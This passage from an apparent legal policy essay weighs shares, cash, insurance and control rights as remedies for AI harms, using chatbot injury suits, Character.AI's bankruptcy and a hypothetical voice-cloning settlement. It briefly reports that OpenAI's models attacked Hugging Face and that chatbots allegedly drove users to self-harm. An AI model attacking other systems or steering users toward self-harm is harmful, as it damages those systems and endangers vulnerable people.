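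Disney sought shares in OpenAI without a lawsuit. In December 2025 it agreed to license more than 200 characters to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants for more shares. Disney would have paid for its main stake, so this was an investment rather than compensation. The plan fell through in March 2026, when OpenAI decided to close Sora.

When a record company takes a stake, its musicians may receive little of the money. The major record companies got shares in the streaming service Spotify when they licensed their music to it. Warner sold its shares in 2018 for $504 million and credited about a quarter of that to its artists. In a similar dispute, the American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Warner and Universal over money from AI settlements, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).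 A record company that owned part of Suno, an AI music generator, would also profit if generated songs replaced some of its musicians' work. Musicians therefore need their own representatives in negotiations with AI developers, even when a record company owns the copyrights.

### Injuries linked to chatbots

Courts can easily identify the families who have sued over deaths and self-harm, but have not yet ruled on who was responsible. By late October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's summary of court records. Megan Garcia sued the startup Character.AI, its founders and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died. In May 2025 a judge let most of her claims proceed, treating the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in it, such as an alleged lack of age checks. Garcia's case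 and three others ended in October 2026 after a wider settlement, whose terms are not in the court records.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy that same month, with more than $50 million in debt. It blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the app, its models and other assets at a December auction with a bid of over $32 million, according to Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately bid $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and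 8 December.

Shares would have served the families badly. A 10% stake in Character.AI would have been worth about $250 million at the valuation implied by its 2024 deal with Google, which was about $2.5 billion. A tenth of the winning bids is about $5 million, and shareholders may well get nothing because creditors are paid first. The families may not have needed Character.AI's money, because Google was also part of the settlement.

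Control rights would have had a different weakness, because a seat on Character.AI's board would have given the families no say over the app once a buyer owned it. The company asked to sell its assets free and clear of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). To protect later users, a settlement has to bind whoever buys the product, as Purdue's plan did with its limits on opioid marketing.

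Attorneys general influenced the sale without owning anything. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that officials from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to a plan to sell chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million that belonged to minors. At their urging, the court ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman. Character.AI now says the buyer will not receive minors' accounts or data, and the states' pressure probably helped.

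OpenAI has much more money, and it faces many more claims. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes suits alleging that ChatGPT drove people to self-harm and, in some cases, suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Eight states sued OpenAI in the same week. Bernard and Hendrix compare many of their claims to those the states had just settled with Meta for cash and product changes. A similar settlement would suit OpenAI's case better than a stake in the company.

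The earlier model predicts that a bereaved parent would vote her shares like an ordinary investor, because she would suffer little of the chatbot's future harm. That prediction seems wrong for parents who sue partly to protect other people's children. They might value a seat on a safety committee more than shares, provided it came with a right to see reports of serious incidents.

### Job loss

A translator who loses work can't easily show which developer's model replaced her, or that her customers would otherwise have stayed. People whom employers would have hired if not for AI are even harder to identify. The law also doesn't usually let workers sue a company for selling a product that does their job more cheaply, so they have no claim to exchange for shares. A tax or public fund suits job losses better, because it can help people who lose work without anyone having to decide which company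 was responsible.

### A developer worth $200 billion

Suppose a developer worth $200 billion causes $20 billion of harm, and regulators had a 50% chance of catching it. Dividing the harm by the chance of detection gives a penalty of $40 billion, so the company gives a victims' trust enough new shares to own 20% of the company.

The victims lost only $20 billion, so the other $20 billion is only for deterrence. If the developer can raise $20 billion in cash, it should pay that to the victims and pay the rest in shares. The company would be worth $180 billion after the cash payment, so $20 billion of new shares would be about 11% of all its shares, including the new ones. The old owners would lose $40 billion either way, but the victims' compensation for their losses would no longer depend on the share price.

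If the trust receives only shares and keeps them, the amount victims receive could vary enormously. The table assumes the company issues no more shares.

| Company's later value | Value of the 20% stake | Compared with the $20 billion of harm |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | $400 billion | 20 times |
| $200 billion | $40 billion | Twice |
| $20 billion | $4 billion | One fifth |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

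A stake can have a fair average value and still be a poor way to compensate victims. Suppose the developer has a one in ten chance of becoming worth $2 trillion and will otherwise become worthless. Ignoring interest, the developer is worth $200 billion today and the stake is worth $40 billion. Giving it up costs the old owners $40 billion on average, so the remedy still deters them, but the victims have a nine in ten chance of getting nothing.

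Selling early avoids most of this risk. The trust could sell half its shares to pay the victims and give the rest to a public fund. If it couldn't find buyers immediately, the settlement could limit the victims' payment to their losses plus interest. If the company were worth $2 trillion, selling 1% of it would cover their $20 billion. The surplus should go to the public, because returning it to the company would weaken the deterrent.

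### Why catastrophe is different

Now suppose the harm is $2 trillion. Everyone would notice a disaster of that size, so the penalty needs no adjustment for the chance of detection. But even if a court took every share, the shares would be worth only $200 billion at their earlier price, a tenth of the harm, and probably far less after the disaster.

Owners who can lose only $200 billion will take too few precautions against a disaster that would do $2 trillion of harm. For example, a $5 billion precaution might make the disaster one percentage point less likely. That would save the public $20 billion on average but save the owners at most $2 billion, so owners who care only about money would refuse to pay for it. In the worst disasters, there might be no working courts to transfer the shares and nobody left to receive them, so an effective remedy has to act earlier.

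The law professor Gabriel Weil offers one in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's losses, when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe. Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $2 trillion disaster, an average loss of $200 million. It also carries a 1 in 100 chance of a small accident with the same cause. If a court charges the developer $20 billion whenever the small accident happens, the average penalty is also $200 million, which matches the average loss from the disaster. The $200 billion developer could pay by issuing new shares that make up 10% of all its shares afterward.

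OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which came close to providing a real test case. Under Weil's proposal, a court could consider both what Hugging Face lost and what similar behaviour by a more capable model might have done.

American courts would probably resist such awards. They usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Supreme Court has said that awards of more than nine times the victim's losses will rarely be constitutional. If the small accident did $10 million of damage, the award in the example would be 2,000 times as large. Judges would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. A developer facing penalties this large would have a strong reason to hide its near misses, so the rule would need compulsory incident reports. Some disasters might also happen without a smaller accident first.

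Weil also proposes compulsory insurance, which would stop a startup from escaping large awards by having no money. An insurer might refuse to cover a dangerous release or charge less to a developer that took precautions, and either would affect the company before anyone was hurt. But insurers can't pay for a $2 trillion disaster. The insurance and shared fund that American nuclear operators must pay into provide only about $16 billion for an accident. Insurance would therefore work best alongside near-miss damages, which insurers could cover even if they were large enough to influence developers.

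A control right granted before any harm occurs can prevent a disaster without anyone having to estimate what the disaster would cost. OpenAI's safety committee can already stop a release, and a law could require every large developer to give a similar veto to people who don't profit from its sales. The holders would need to hear about dangers quickly and be willing to delay a valuable product. A veto at one developer wouldn't stop a competitor from releasing something equally dangerous, so the whole industry would have to be covered for vetoes to be of much use against catastrophe.

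On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits (Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026).

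The nonprofits are not seeking a stake, and a stake would fit their aims badly, since the halt they want would make the shares worth much less. Their suit avoids the problem of waiting until the company can't pay. But they are asking a judge to halt much of an industry largely because of what that industry might do later. The judge might be more willing to order something narrower, such as outside tests before each release.

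### A design for the cases that fit

A hypothetical private startup sells cloned voices. It copied the voices of 20,000 performers without permission, costing them $100 million. Criminals also used its product to cheat 5,000 people out of $50 million. The startup is worth $1 billion but can spare only $40 million in cash.

The performers and the fraud victims should have separate representatives and lawyers from the start, and both groups should have to approve how they divide the money. A third representative should speak for people who may be defrauded later, as one does for future claimants in asbestos bankruptcies.

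The groups should settle the conduct order before the size of the stake. The order could require the startup to delete the copied voices and to confirm each speaker's consent before cloning any other voice. An outside tester would regularly try to clone voices without consent and publish the results. The order would bind any buyer of the business, and a court or state attorney general would enforce it.

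Suppose these rules reduce the startup's value to $800 million. It pays the $40 million in cash, perhaps first to people who have lost their savings, and is then worth $760 million. It still owes $110 million, so it gives a victims' trust new shares equal to about 14.5% of the enlarged total. A larger penalty for deterrence would require more shares, which could go to a public fund.

The trust's shares should carry no votes, because its trustees would have to prioritise financial returns. The shares should rank equally with any preferred shares that later investors receive. If the trust can't sell its shares within five years, the startup should have to buy them at a price set by an independent valuer, in instalments if necessary.

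A separate safety share, like the one suggested for PG&E, would carry the control rights. Performers and a consumer group would choose who exercises them. Those representatives could appoint one director, see the tester's full reports and block any weakening of the consent checks. They should not be able to stop the startup's lawful business, because performers compete with cloned voices and might want to close it. If the startup is sold, the safety share and the conduct order should both bind the buyer.

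The longest lock-up should apply to the founders, who decide how the startup behaves. They could not sell their shares until the startup passed its tests two years in a row and the trust had a chance to sell. The trust could sell privately at any time. If the startup went public, the trust would accept a lock-up of a few months.

The startup might fail before the trust sold any shares, as Character.AI did within months of agreeing to settle with the families. The settlement could say that any unpaid part of the $110 million becomes a debt again if the startup goes bankrupt, but this might not help much, because American bankruptcy law can give a claim that arises from owning shares no higher priority than the shares themselves. The trustees should therefore take the first reasonable offer for at least part of the stake.
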